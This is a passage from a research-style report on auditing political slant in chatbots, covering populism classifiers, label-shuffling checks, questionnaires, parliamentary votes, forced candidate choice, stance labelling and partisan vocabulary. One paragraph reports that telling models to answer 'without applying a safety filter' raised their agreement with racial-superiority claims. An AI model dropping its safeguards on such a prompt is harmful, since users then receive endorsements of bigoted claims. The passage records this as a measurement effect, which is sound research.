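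Jankowski and Huber then deliberately repeated the Austrian accident. They randomly reassigned the party labels among each country's manifestos, retrained the model and calculated new scores. They did this 500 times for most countries and 100 times for the Netherlands and Spain, which had larger datasets. The scores correlated on average at 0.69 with POPPA, an expert survey of populism in parties, and at 0.56 with V-Party, even though scores from random text should have no systematic relationship with expert opinion.

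Di Cocco and Monechi acknowledged the Austrian error and accepted that their method could produce misleading correlations. But when they reshuffled the labels 100 times, the correlations with expert surveys were always considerably lower than with the correct labels, so they concluded that the content of the manifestos did affect the scores. With the Austrian labels corrected and a different learning algorithm, their three correlations were between 0.72 and 0.82.

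The two sets of results are compatible. Di Cocco and Monechi compared parties from all the countries together, and Jankowski and Huber agree that correct labels do better in that comparison. Within countries, the original scores matched POPPA significantly better than the random ones only in France and the Netherlands. Even there, the improvement does not show that the models measured populism, because correct labels put all of a party's manifestos in the same group, which makes the party's name a more reliable clue. Jankowski and Huber have the stronger case, since a manifesto's content can affect its score without being populist.

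### Two checks for any political classifier

Label shuffling and feature inspection are useful for any classifier of political lean, including one that an auditor trains on left-wing and right-wing texts and then applies to chatbot answers.

In a label-shuffling test, the auditor randomly reassigns the labels, retrains the classifier, and recalculates the result that was supposed to show it worked. After a few hundred repetitions, the auditor can see how often random labels do as well as the real ones. If the original labels were assigned to whole documents or speakers, the auditor needs to shuffle them at that level. Shuffling sentence by sentence would give every manifesto a similar mixture of labels, so the correlation would disappear and the auditor would miss the flaw in Di Cocco and Monechi's method.

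A classifier that fails this check has not been shown to measure anything about the texts beyond their labels. Even if it passes, it may be picking up real differences between the texts, such as party names or Catalan, instead of populism. The auditor therefore also needs to inspect the features by finding the words that most affect the predictions and asking whether they belong to the concept of populism. If a word looks suspicious, the auditor can remove it, retrain the classifier and see which scores change.

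Feature inspection requires judgement, and a list of common words may have no obvious meaning, as in France and Italy. It also helps to hold out entire parties from the training data instead of random sentences. If a classifier trained only on left-wing populists can't recognise right-wing ones, it has probably learned the host ideology instead of populism.

### Labelling sentences for populism and ideology separately

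A better approach is to have people label the sentences themselves. For *PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag* (2023), Erhard, Hanke and colleagues had five politics students each read the same 8,795 sentences from speeches given in the German parliament between 2013 and 2021. The students marked anti-elitism and people-centrism separately, and only where the speaker used moralising language. If they marked either, they could also mark a left-wing or right-wing host ideology.

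The resulting classifier, PopBERT, gives each sentence four separate scores. The table shows how well the coders agreed with each other and how well PopBERT predicted their labels. Agreement is measured with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Agreement between coders (kappa) | PopBERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| People-centrism | 0.24 | 0.70 |
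| Left-wing host ideology | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Right-wing host ideology | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The classifier does well even though the coders often disagreed, partly because Erhard and colleagues counted a label as present if even one of the five coders had applied it. They argue that a trained coder in the minority may have noticed a real aspect of populism. The F1 scores therefore measure how well PopBERT predicts whether at least one coder would apply a label, which is a low threshold for calling a sentence populist.

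Some of PopBERT's examples suggest that the threshold is too low for an audit. The model assigns a 0.99 probability of anti-elitism to the sentence "The opposition is already on an intellectual summer break," an ordinary insult between parties that Rooduijn and Pauwels's coders would probably have excluded.

The ideology scores may also partly measure topic. PopBERT assigns a 0.96 probability of right-wing ideology to a complaint that the government is hastily passing "one asylum package after another". A left-wing speaker who thought the packages too harsh could have made the same complaint. An auditor using this score on chatbots should check that it doesn't mark every critical answer about asylum as right-wing.

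PopBERT has been tested on politicians from both the left and the right. Four of the five politicians with the highest populism scores in the 2013–17 parliament belonged to the Left party, and four of the top five in the next parliament belonged to the AfD. Party averages for 2017–21 correlated with expert ratings at 0.90 for anti-elitism and 0.75 for people-centrism, though there were only a handful of parties. These correlations are better evidence than Di Cocco and Monechi's because PopBERT's coders labelled sentences by their content rather than by party.

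Erhard and colleagues rank politicians by multiplying each person's average scores for anti-elitism and people-centrism. Multiplying the scores, like taking the minimum, ranks Model B from the earlier example (4 × 4 = 16) above Model A (1 × 9 = 9).

Labelling sentences does not completely separate populism from ideology. If most of the populist sentences in the training data also attack bankers, a classifier may learn that words about banks signal populism. Jankowski and Huber expect this bias to be much smaller than with party labels, because every positive example contains some populism.

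Another way to avoid party labels is to generate the examples. Halterman (2023), in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, trained a classifier on sentences that a language model had written to be populist and others it had written to describe policy positions. The average scores of real manifestos then predicted which parties were on the PopuList. The list was a fair test because the classifier had not learned from it. But the classifier could also have learned to separate heated language from policy detail, so its features would need inspection too.

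### A classifier trained on one politician

*Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* shows how much a classifier can depend on the speaker in its training data, even when the text is carefully labelled. Four students labelled about 15,000 sentences from 70 of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign speeches for anti-elitism and people-centrism. About 7 per cent contained either. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model suited to classification, on 56 speeches and tested it on the 14 most recent.

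RoBERTa reached an average F1 of 0.746 across neutral, anti-elitist and people-centred sentences. A simpler classifier that used only words and short phrases reached 0.630, so vocabulary alone was enough for much of the task. When the expert who had trained the student labellers relabelled the test speeches, RoBERTa's labels matched the expert's more closely than the students' labels did (0.800 compared with 0.737).

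Feature inspection was less encouraging, because the words most predictive of anti-elitism included "Washington" and "Hillary" as well as "establishment", "rigged" and "corrupt". Hillary Clinton was Trump's opponent in 2016, and her name is unlikely to help identify populism outside that campaign. The model often misclassified sentences that mentioned her or "the American people".

The researchers then tested the classifier on English translations of six speeches by five European politicians. They compared it with two general-purpose language models from 2025, which received a definition of populism and information on how often each label usually occurs, but had no special training on Trump.

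| Model | F1 on Trump's speeches | F1 on European speeches |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on Trump | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 (14B), with instructions only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions only | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The specialised classifier lost about a third of its score, while the general models scored about the same as before. A chatbot's answer about tax policy probably differs from a Trump rally speech at least as much as a Marine Le Pen speech does, so an auditor should expect a similar loss.

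RoBERTa was tested on only one left-wing populist, Alexis Tsipras of Greece. Trump and four of the Europeans are right-wing populists. RoBERTa did better on Tsipras (0.55) than on any of the four right-wing Europeans (0.33 to 0.49), so there is no sign that it works only on the right. But a few hundred sentences from one politician are too little evidence to rule that out.

### Language models as coders

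The general models in that comparison coded sentences by applying a written definition instead of learning from thousands of labels. This makes them easy to use on new kinds of text, but their threshold for populism may differ from that of human coders. In the European speeches, the human coders marked 12.9 per cent of sentences as populist and Gemini marked 26.6 per cent. When Gemini reasoned before answering, it labelled even more of Trump's sentences as populist and was less accurate.

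*Populism Meets AI* gave language models much more guidance. It used holistic grading, in which a trained coder reads an entire speech and scores it from 0 for little or no populism to 2 for strong and consistent populism. The models received an adapted version of the human coders' training material, including ten example speeches with explanations of their scores. The examples ranged from a speech by Tony Blair, scored 0, to one by Evo Morales, the left-wing former president of Bolivia, scored 2.

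The researchers tested ten model set-ups on 12 speeches, with five runs each. The best two, versions of Qwen3 and GPT-5 that reasoned before answering, differed from the human scores by an average of 0.13 and 0.15 points. The weakest, Llama 4 Scout, was off by 0.41. The better models tended to avoid the top of the scale. For example, GPT-5 gave an average score of 1.7 to a campaign speech by Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, that human coders had scored at 2.

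GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.97 with the human scores, but the test was easier than this suggests. Three of Erdoğan's speeches had human scores above 1.7, and the other nine speeches, mostly by David Cameron of Britain and Milo Đukanović of Montenegro, scored 0.5 or less. A rule that gave 1 to those three speeches and 0 to the rest would have a correlation of 0.98. GPT-5 did more than recognise the speaker, since it gave Erdoğan's speech to an international audience about 0.2, as the human coders did. Still, the test gives little evidence of how well GPT-5 scores moderate populism, which an auditor would be more likely to find in a chatbot's answers.

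The 12 speeches also included none by a left-wing populist. The examples in the instructions included two left-wing populists, Morales and Mexico's Andrés Manuel López Obrador, but nobody checked whether the models scored new left-wing cases correctly. Before using this method to compare a chatbot's left-wing and right-wing answers, an auditor would need to test it on both.

### Checking that a model follows the definition

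Label shuffling doesn't apply to a model that learns from instructions, but such a model may also reach the right answers for the wrong reasons. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that a model may rely on what it already associates with a label and ignore the definition in the codebook, the written instructions coders use to apply each label. Their example is "protest", which includes rallies in support of a cause under one research project's definition but not under another's. The small models they tested, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, had trouble following such codebooks without further training.

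"Populism" carries the same risk, because a model may fall back on the everyday meanings that Mudde excluded. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use a check that would help here. They replace category names with codes such as "L001", leave the definitions unchanged, and see whether the model's accuracy changes. If a model labels fewer answers correctly when "populist" becomes "L001", it was relying partly on the name.

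An auditor can also change the definition of populism while keeping the name. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) examines whether the rules in a definition, and not only its wording, affect a model's labels. The auditor could first require the enemy to be an elite, as Mudde does, and then allow other groups, as Moffitt and Tormey do. A passage that sets the people against immigrants should be labelled populist only under the second definition. If the label stays the same, the model is probably using its own idea of populism.

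A model that follows instructions will also follow bad ones. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reports that models confidently apply incorrect definitions, so a model's confidence is not evidence that the codebook is well written. Human coders can make up for gaps in a codebook through training and discussion. Tai and Li describe a codebook on how politicians claim credit for decisions. The original team reached an agreement of 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha), but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43.

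More recent models are better at coding text than the early results suggest. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models and three doctoral students. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the disagreements were mostly over the same ambiguous texts. Clearer codebooks reduced disagreement among both the students and the more capable models. When several models disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is populist, the auditor should reread the definition before deciding that one is wrong.

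## Measuring a model's positions on issues

To find out whether a model favours a wealth tax, auditors need a different measure from a populism score. They can ask the model to agree or disagree with a statement, vote on a motion, name a candidate, or write a text whose stance someone then labels. All four methods are meant to measure position alone, but style can affect the result of each.

### Agree-or-disagree questionnaires

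In a questionnaire, the auditor shows the model statements, such as "A wealth tax should be introduced", each with a fixed set of answers. Each answer has a number, and the auditor adds up the numbers for the model's answers to get a score. The best-known example is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores the model on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

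The test's scoring rule is not public. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and recording the resulting coordinates. They found that 18 statements affect the economic axis, 43 the social axis, and one neither. Changing a single answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, or the social coordinate by 0.47. A change of wording that flips a few economic answers can therefore noticeably shift a model's economic coordinate.

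The wording of a statement can affect whether a model agrees with it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) lists propositions for an audit in Sweden, including "A wealth tax should be introduced", "The tax on capital should be increased" and "The rich should pay more tax". A model might agree only with the last because it favors other ways of taxing the rich, or because of the phrase "the rich". Separating these explanations would require rewording a single policy without changing its meaning.

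The answer scale also mixes position with manner, because "strongly agree" differs from "agree" partly in tone. Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to answer as a centrist. On economic statements, the share of answers at either extreme fell from 61 to 21 per cent, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71 to 64 per cent. A model's coordinate can therefore move towards the centre while the model still takes the same side on most statements.

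### How the instructions change the coordinates

Early audits often gave a model the test once, with one set of instructions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues criticised this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Chen, Burakowski and colleagues cite that paper in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) for two problems: small changes in a statement's wording can change the answer, and an answer chosen from fixed options does not show how strong the preference is.

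Debevc and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format and other features for each model and condition. They also read the probability that the model gave to each answer, so a narrow preference would not count as a certain one. For example, suppose the four answers score −2, −1, +1 and +2, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected score is:

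(0.1 × −2) + (0.2 × −1) + (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) = +0.5

Recording only the most likely answer would give +1.

The larger models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the size of the lean depended on how the test was given. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, a sizeable shift for Gemma 3 12B, whose economic coordinate was −2.73. Rewording the instructions or changing the format of the answer keys, such as from letters to numbers, also moved the results. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test brought most runs slightly closer to the centre.

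One instruction was to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, the instruction raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, and agreement that astrology is accurate by 1.20 steps. These were the most striking of many comparisons, so they probably overstate the typical effect. The astrology result suggests that the instruction made the models more likely to agree with statements in general, which would appear on a questionnaire as a change in political position.

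Even the order of the answers can make a model appear to have an ideology. A model that always chose the first option would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the answers and of their keys so that such habits would cancel out. After this correction, Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre, but its individual answers pointed left or right, and libertarian or authoritarian, about as often as chance would predict. Its answers barely depended on the statements, so its score did not show a centrist position.

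### Votes on real parliamentary motions

Questionnaires cover only a few dozen issues, which someone has to choose. Chen and colleagues instead used motions that parliaments had already voted on: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They told each model to answer only with a vote for or against each motion, though the Spanish version also allowed abstentions. They then compared the model's votes with those of 9 to 15 parties in each country.

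A motion usually begins with reasons for supporting it. Chen and colleagues removed these reasons because persuasive wording might influence the vote, and kept only the clauses that propose an action. This is a good way to reduce the effect of style, but politicians also wrote the remaining clauses. For example, a proposal to stop "mass immigration" and one to reduce the number of residence permits might have similar effects but sound very different.

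The models agreed most with left-wing, green and social democratic parties, and least with conservative and far-right ones. Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on a map, using a formula that predicts expert ratings of parties from their votes. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 5 to 6 on a cultural scale from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist, while the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. The map makes the models look culturally moderate, although comparing votes directly shows high agreement with progressive parties. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to no more than 15 parties per country, so the direct vote comparison is easier to trust than the models' exact positions on the map.

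Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that voted for every motion would agree with each party on the share of motions that party had supported. The model would seem closest to whichever party voted yes most often, even if it had no preference between policies. An audit of this kind should report how often each model votes yes.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of a party cue, which is any sign of which party or camp a text comes from. They attributed the same motion to each party in turn and calculated the change in support:

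Change = share of motions supported with the party named − share supported with no party named

A model that supported 60 per cent of motions with no party named and 50 per cent when a particular party was named would score −10 percentage points for that party. Naming a right-wing party usually reduced support, especially in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but in Spain, naming almost any party increased Llama 2 7B's support. Even without the name, a party's usual vocabulary or demands may identify it.

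When Chen and colleagues reworded the voting instruction, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose", smaller models sometimes changed their votes, but the overall left-leaning pattern remained. The models were old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for describing the chatbots people now use.

### Forcing a choice between candidates

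In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. Each question named a race but not its candidates or their parties, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on Convovo's data and code. Convovo told the models to name one person and not to hedge or simply describe both sides. The models could search the web, and Convovo asked about each of 479 races three times.

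| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Most frequent party among those answers | Democrats: 1,082 (97.4 per cent) | Republicans: 952 (91.7 per cent) |

The headline percentages exclude refusals and other candidates. With these included, GPT named Democrats in 75 per cent of answers and Grok named Republicans in 66 per cent. Both figures still show a strong partisan pattern.

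The pattern is less informative about policy because a candidate has a party, a record, a reputation and a set of promises, and the choice does not show which of these mattered. If a model picked the Democrat wherever it could find one, its choices in 479 races would repeatedly show its party preference without revealing its position on a wealth tax.

When a model can search the web, the style of the pages it reads might influence its choice, for example if one candidate's profile is flattering. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports stark differences between Grok's and GPT's sources and search patterns. Convovo also ran a version without search that listed the candidates and their parties. In that version, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because both the search setting and the information in the question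 changed, the results don't show which change caused the refusals.

Convovo tested the models through an API, which developers use to build a model into their own software. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, and OpenAI said that the API test did not represent what using ChatGPT is like. Requests to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of text, that Convovo could not see or remove. The test shows how these models responded when a developer's request pushed them to choose, but ordinary app users might never get such an answer.

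### Stance labels on open-ended writing

People ask chatbots to write something more often than they ask them to cast a vote. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, Bruinsma and colleagues gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, including policy briefs, speeches and Instagram captions. The tasks came from IssueBench, a collection based on real users' requests. They covered 107 issues, mostly taken from popular online guides that match voters with parties.

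Each task had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea, and one that called it a bad idea. This gave 148,302 requests, of which 146,350 produced usable texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as a refusal or as one of five stances:

- only pro (+2)
- mostly pro (+1)
- neutral or ambivalent (0)
- mostly con (−1)
- only con (−2)

A model's position on an issue is its average score over the neutral versions, leaving out refusals. For the proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con:

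(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. For each model, the next table shows the number of issues, out of 107, on which at least half of the model's texts received the same label.

| Model | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | Mostly or only con |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 0 |
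| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

No model mainly opposed any proposal, which is suspicious because the list covers both left-wing and right-wing policies. Bruinsma and colleagues note that the wording and selection of the proposals may partly explain this. Their example of a neutral request, given in English, is for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that followed this request would argue in favour, whatever its usual position.

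The same problem appears with two of the gender proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Since the first would extend the recognition of gender identity and the second would undo an existing reform, support for both looks more like a habit of arguing for the proposal in the request than a consistent position.

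Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models received the same requests. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Grok also writes one-sided texts more often, which could raise its score on any proposal. But that tendency can't explain why it scored lower than the others on the proposal for a third legal gender. These results are good evidence that Grok's texts were more conservative than the other models' on some issues.

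The stance labels depend partly on style. If two texts recommend a wealth tax equally firmly, but one adds a sentence about administrative costs, that text scores +1 and the other scores +2. A text that spends equal space on both sides and then ends with "Congress should pass the tax" might score 0, although it recommends a policy. The writing task also affects the labels, since a manifesto usually has less room for caveats than a research report.

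People also need to check the Swedish labels. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 texts for two human coders but had not finished that check. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), the same labelling model achieved an average F1 of 0.81 across the six labels when compared with human labels on 500 English and Chinese texts. That is encouraging, but it does not show how well the model handles Swedish texts about Swedish politics.

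### Comparing the texts with parties

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 issues. The parties' positions could be −2, −1, +1 or +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant amount. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a Chalmers University of Technology press release about the study, describes most of the models as near the middle of Swedish politics.

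Part of this result comes from how the measure treats neutral texts. A model that scored 0 on every issue would be closest to the party that chose the milder answers (−1 and +1) most often, even if that party was far to the left or right. GPT wrote so many neutral texts that its distances to parties probably depend a lot on how strongly the parties stated their views. Scores for individual issues are more useful, especially for Grok, whose average distances to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates were almost equal despite its conservative texts on migration and gender.

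### How the prompt language changes the stance

Lim and Röttger used the same stance labels to test the effect of language. They chose 60 issues from about 13,400 US and Chinese news articles and combined them with 100 writing tasks, three framings and two languages. This produced 36,000 requests for each of four models. The table adds together the "only" and "mostly" labels for issues about China.

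| Model | Pro, English | Pro, Chinese | Con, English | Con, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

Three of the four models wrote more critical texts than favourable ones in English, and the reverse in Chinese. The fourth, Llama, wrote more critical texts than favourable ones in both languages. Across all 60 issues, the language of the request had a slightly larger effect than whether the model came from the United States or China. The average difference between stance distributions was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions.

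Some of this difference may come from translation. For three of the models, "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" was among the issues with the largest differences between languages. In English, "influence campaign" often suggests something covert and hostile, which a literal Chinese translation may not convey. Many of the other issues were topics rather than proposals, such as "U.S. sports governance". For these, a "pro" label may reflect a positive tone more than support for a policy.

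An auditor should report each score with the language it was measured in. Averaging the English and Chinese scores would make GPT-4o mini look fairly balanced on China and hide a large difference between what its English-speaking and Chinese-speaking users might read.

### Why forced choice and free writing can disagree

GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 Swedish issues, yet a newer GPT model picked Democrats in 97 per cent of two-party choices. Differences between the models, countries and questions may explain some of this gap. But the two methods could also give different results for the same model on the same day.

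Suppose a model slightly favours a wealth tax. It gives both sides equal space when asked for an essay, which earns a neutral score of 0, but votes yes every time when it must choose yes or no. The essay score misses this preference and the votes exaggerate it. A forced choice shows which way a model leans, but even 97 per cent agreement with one side does not mean that the preference is strong.

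The instructions also differ, since Convovo's question forbade hedging while a request for an analysis encourages the model to consider several views. A company may have trained its model to write balanced explanations without removing every preference that appears when the model has to choose. Conversely, a model that refuses to pick a candidate may readily write a one-sided speech, because it treats the speech as help with the user's work. Averaged across the issues, every model in the Swedish study followed at least 97 per cent of requests to argue against a proposal.

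Debevc and colleagues compared the two formats more directly by giving the same models the same questionnaire statements in English. The models either chose an answer immediately or wrote a response first and then chose the option that matched it. Writing first moved the average coordinates 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, but both estimates were consistent with no change. When the Qwen models also reasoned before answering, the differences from an immediate choice were larger, at 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompt combinations per model matched exactly, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

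Models can also show a political slant in free writing. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes a test in which the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every political question with only left-leaning arguments. The Post found that Grok leaned left too, although Grok 4.7 later picked mostly Republicans in Convovo's test. Different questions and model versions may explain these conflicts, so none of the results justifies labeling a model "left-wing" or "right-wing" in general.

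Stance-labelled writing is the better starting point for an audit of everyday use because it resembles what people ask for. A forced choice is a useful additional test for preferences that balanced writing may hide. If the two disagree, the auditor should report both results, because an average would describe neither kind of answer.

### Equal scores, different writing

Even an accurate position score leaves out much of what a reader sees. A model that wrote 50 texts entirely for a wealth tax and 50 entirely against it would average 0, as would a model that wrote 100 balanced texts. Reporting how often each label occurs would distinguish these two models, but not models whose texts all received the same label.

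The plain passage and the people-versus-elite passage in favour of the wealth tax would both score +2. One neutral text might call the tax's supporters "economists" and its opponents "wealthy donors", while another might call both groups "campaigners". The texts in each pair would get the same position score, though they might give readers very different impressions of the two sides.

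## Measuring slant from word choice, tone and emphasis

Auditors also measure the writing itself to pick up differences that position scores miss. They compare a text's vocabulary with that of politicians, analyse its sentences, score its tone, or check which facts it includes. Most of these measures also vary with a text's topic or position, so a high score is easy to misread.

### Partisan vocabulary in newspapers

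American politicians have two names for the federal tax on a dead person's assets. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) used differences like this to measure the slant of 433 American newspapers.

They started with the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. After dropping phrases that newspapers print very rarely or very often, they scored the rest by how unevenly the parties used them:

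χ² = (R × d − D × r)² ÷ [(R + D) × (R + r) × (D + d) × (r + d)]

R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and r and d are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. If the two names for the tax were the only phrases in the record, "death tax" would score 0.53. It would score 0 if both parties used it at the same rate, and 1 if Republicans said only "death tax" and Democrats said only "estate tax". A ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would work less well because it would give a top score to any phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat used.

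Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length. For each phrase, they then estimated how its use changed with a politician's ideology, which they measured by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the politician's district or state. This gave a starting level, a, and a slope, b. A newspaper's slant combines all 1,000 phrases:

Slant = sum of b × (f − a) ÷ sum of b²

Here f is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases that the newspaper printed. Suppose the list contained only the two tax names, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8 for "death tax", and a = 0.9 and b = −0.8 for "estate tax". A newspaper that wrote "death tax" 30 per cent of the time would score:

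[0.8 × (0.3 − 0.1) − 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.9)] ÷ (0.8² + 0.8²) = 0.25

Its language would resemble that of a politician whose voters gave Bush 25 per cent.

The real scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings of the newspapers. When Gentzkow and Shapiro scored the politicians, the correlation with Bush's vote share was 0.61, so ideology explained about 37 per cent of the variation. If the same holds for newspapers, about 63 per cent of the variation in their scores is noise.

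They also had to exclude the *Chicago Defender*, whose score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Many of its matches came from one phrase, "African American", which Democrats in Congress used more often than Republicans. The *Defender* is a Black newspaper, so its use of the phrase probably reflected the people it covered more than its politics.

### Partisan vocabulary in chatbots

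*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) applied a similar method to language models. It used the same χ² formula to find the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party in congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022. The models then wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures.

To compare their writing with each party's, Rozado used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of phrase frequencies are identical and rises as they differ:

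Lean = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A model with a divergence of 0.20 from the Democrats and 0.26 from the Republicans would score −0.06, which means its phrases are closer to the Democrats'.

All 20 chatbots in the study came out closer to the Democrats. Six base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants, also leaned that way, but much less. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

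Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with political-lean ratings from AllSides, a media-rating organisation. This correlation is good evidence that the method can rank news outlets from left to right, but it does not show that a score of zero is neutral.

Another of Rozado's results suggests that a score of zero isn't politically neutral. The study included two models that had received extra training on politically slanted text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. One explanation Rozado considers is that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". In that case, a politically neutral text would also score as Democratic. The ranking of the models is therefore easier to trust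 than whether each one scores as Democratic or Republican.

The wording of the questions may also have affected the scores. One topic was "voting rights", a phrase that Democrats use more, so a model could score closer to the Democrats by repeating the question. Other topics, such as Second Amendment rights, might have pushed the scores the other way. To deal with this, an auditor can exclude any phrase in the prompt from the count.

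### Phrases that carry both style and position

Lists of partisan phrases contain two kinds of entry. Some are rival names for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". Others name topics that one party talks about more, such as "minimum wage" for Democrats and "stem cell" for Republicans in 2005. A model that wrote ten answers against raising the minimum wage would use a Democratic phrase in every one.

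Counting only rival names for the same thing removes most of the effect of topic. In 2005, the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often. Even the *Times* used "estate tax" more often, so equal use of the two names is a poor definition of neutrality.

Rival names for the same group mix style with position. "Illegal immigrants", one of the Republican phrases in Rozado's study, emphasizes a broken law, while "undocumented immigrants", which the American left tends to prefer, emphasizes missing papers. Each name frames the issue and also works as a party cue, because readers associate it with one side. Someone who wants to deport more people has a reason to choose "illegal immigrants", so the phrase is some evidence of the writer's position. The evidence is weak, though, because a model could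 also write "Congress should let illegal immigrants apply for citizenship" or "Congress should deport more undocumented immigrants", and a phrase count would get the position wrong in both cases.

Politicians choose their terms for an issue because they expect the wording to change opinions. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote a 2005 memo by the Republican consultant Frank Luntz, who advised candidates to talk about "personalizing" Social Security, the public pension system, and never about "privatizing" it. According to Luntz, two-thirds of Americans supported "personalizing" it, but only one-third supported "privatizing" it. If a name can make that much difference, a model that always uses one side's terms could influence readers without recommending anything. An auditor should report the model's choice of terms for each issue as framing, next to its position on that issue.

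### Sentence length, function words and readability

Stylometry measures writing habits that have little to do with a text's subject, such as sentence length or how often the writer uses function words like "the" and "of". Researchers often use it to work out who wrote a text. One common measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

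Grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The two plain passages about the wealth tax at the start of the report each have 16 words in two sentences. The passage for the tax has 21 syllables and a reading grade of 3.0, and the passage against it has 22 syllables and a reading grade of 3.8. Their positions are opposite, but they would be about equally easy to read.

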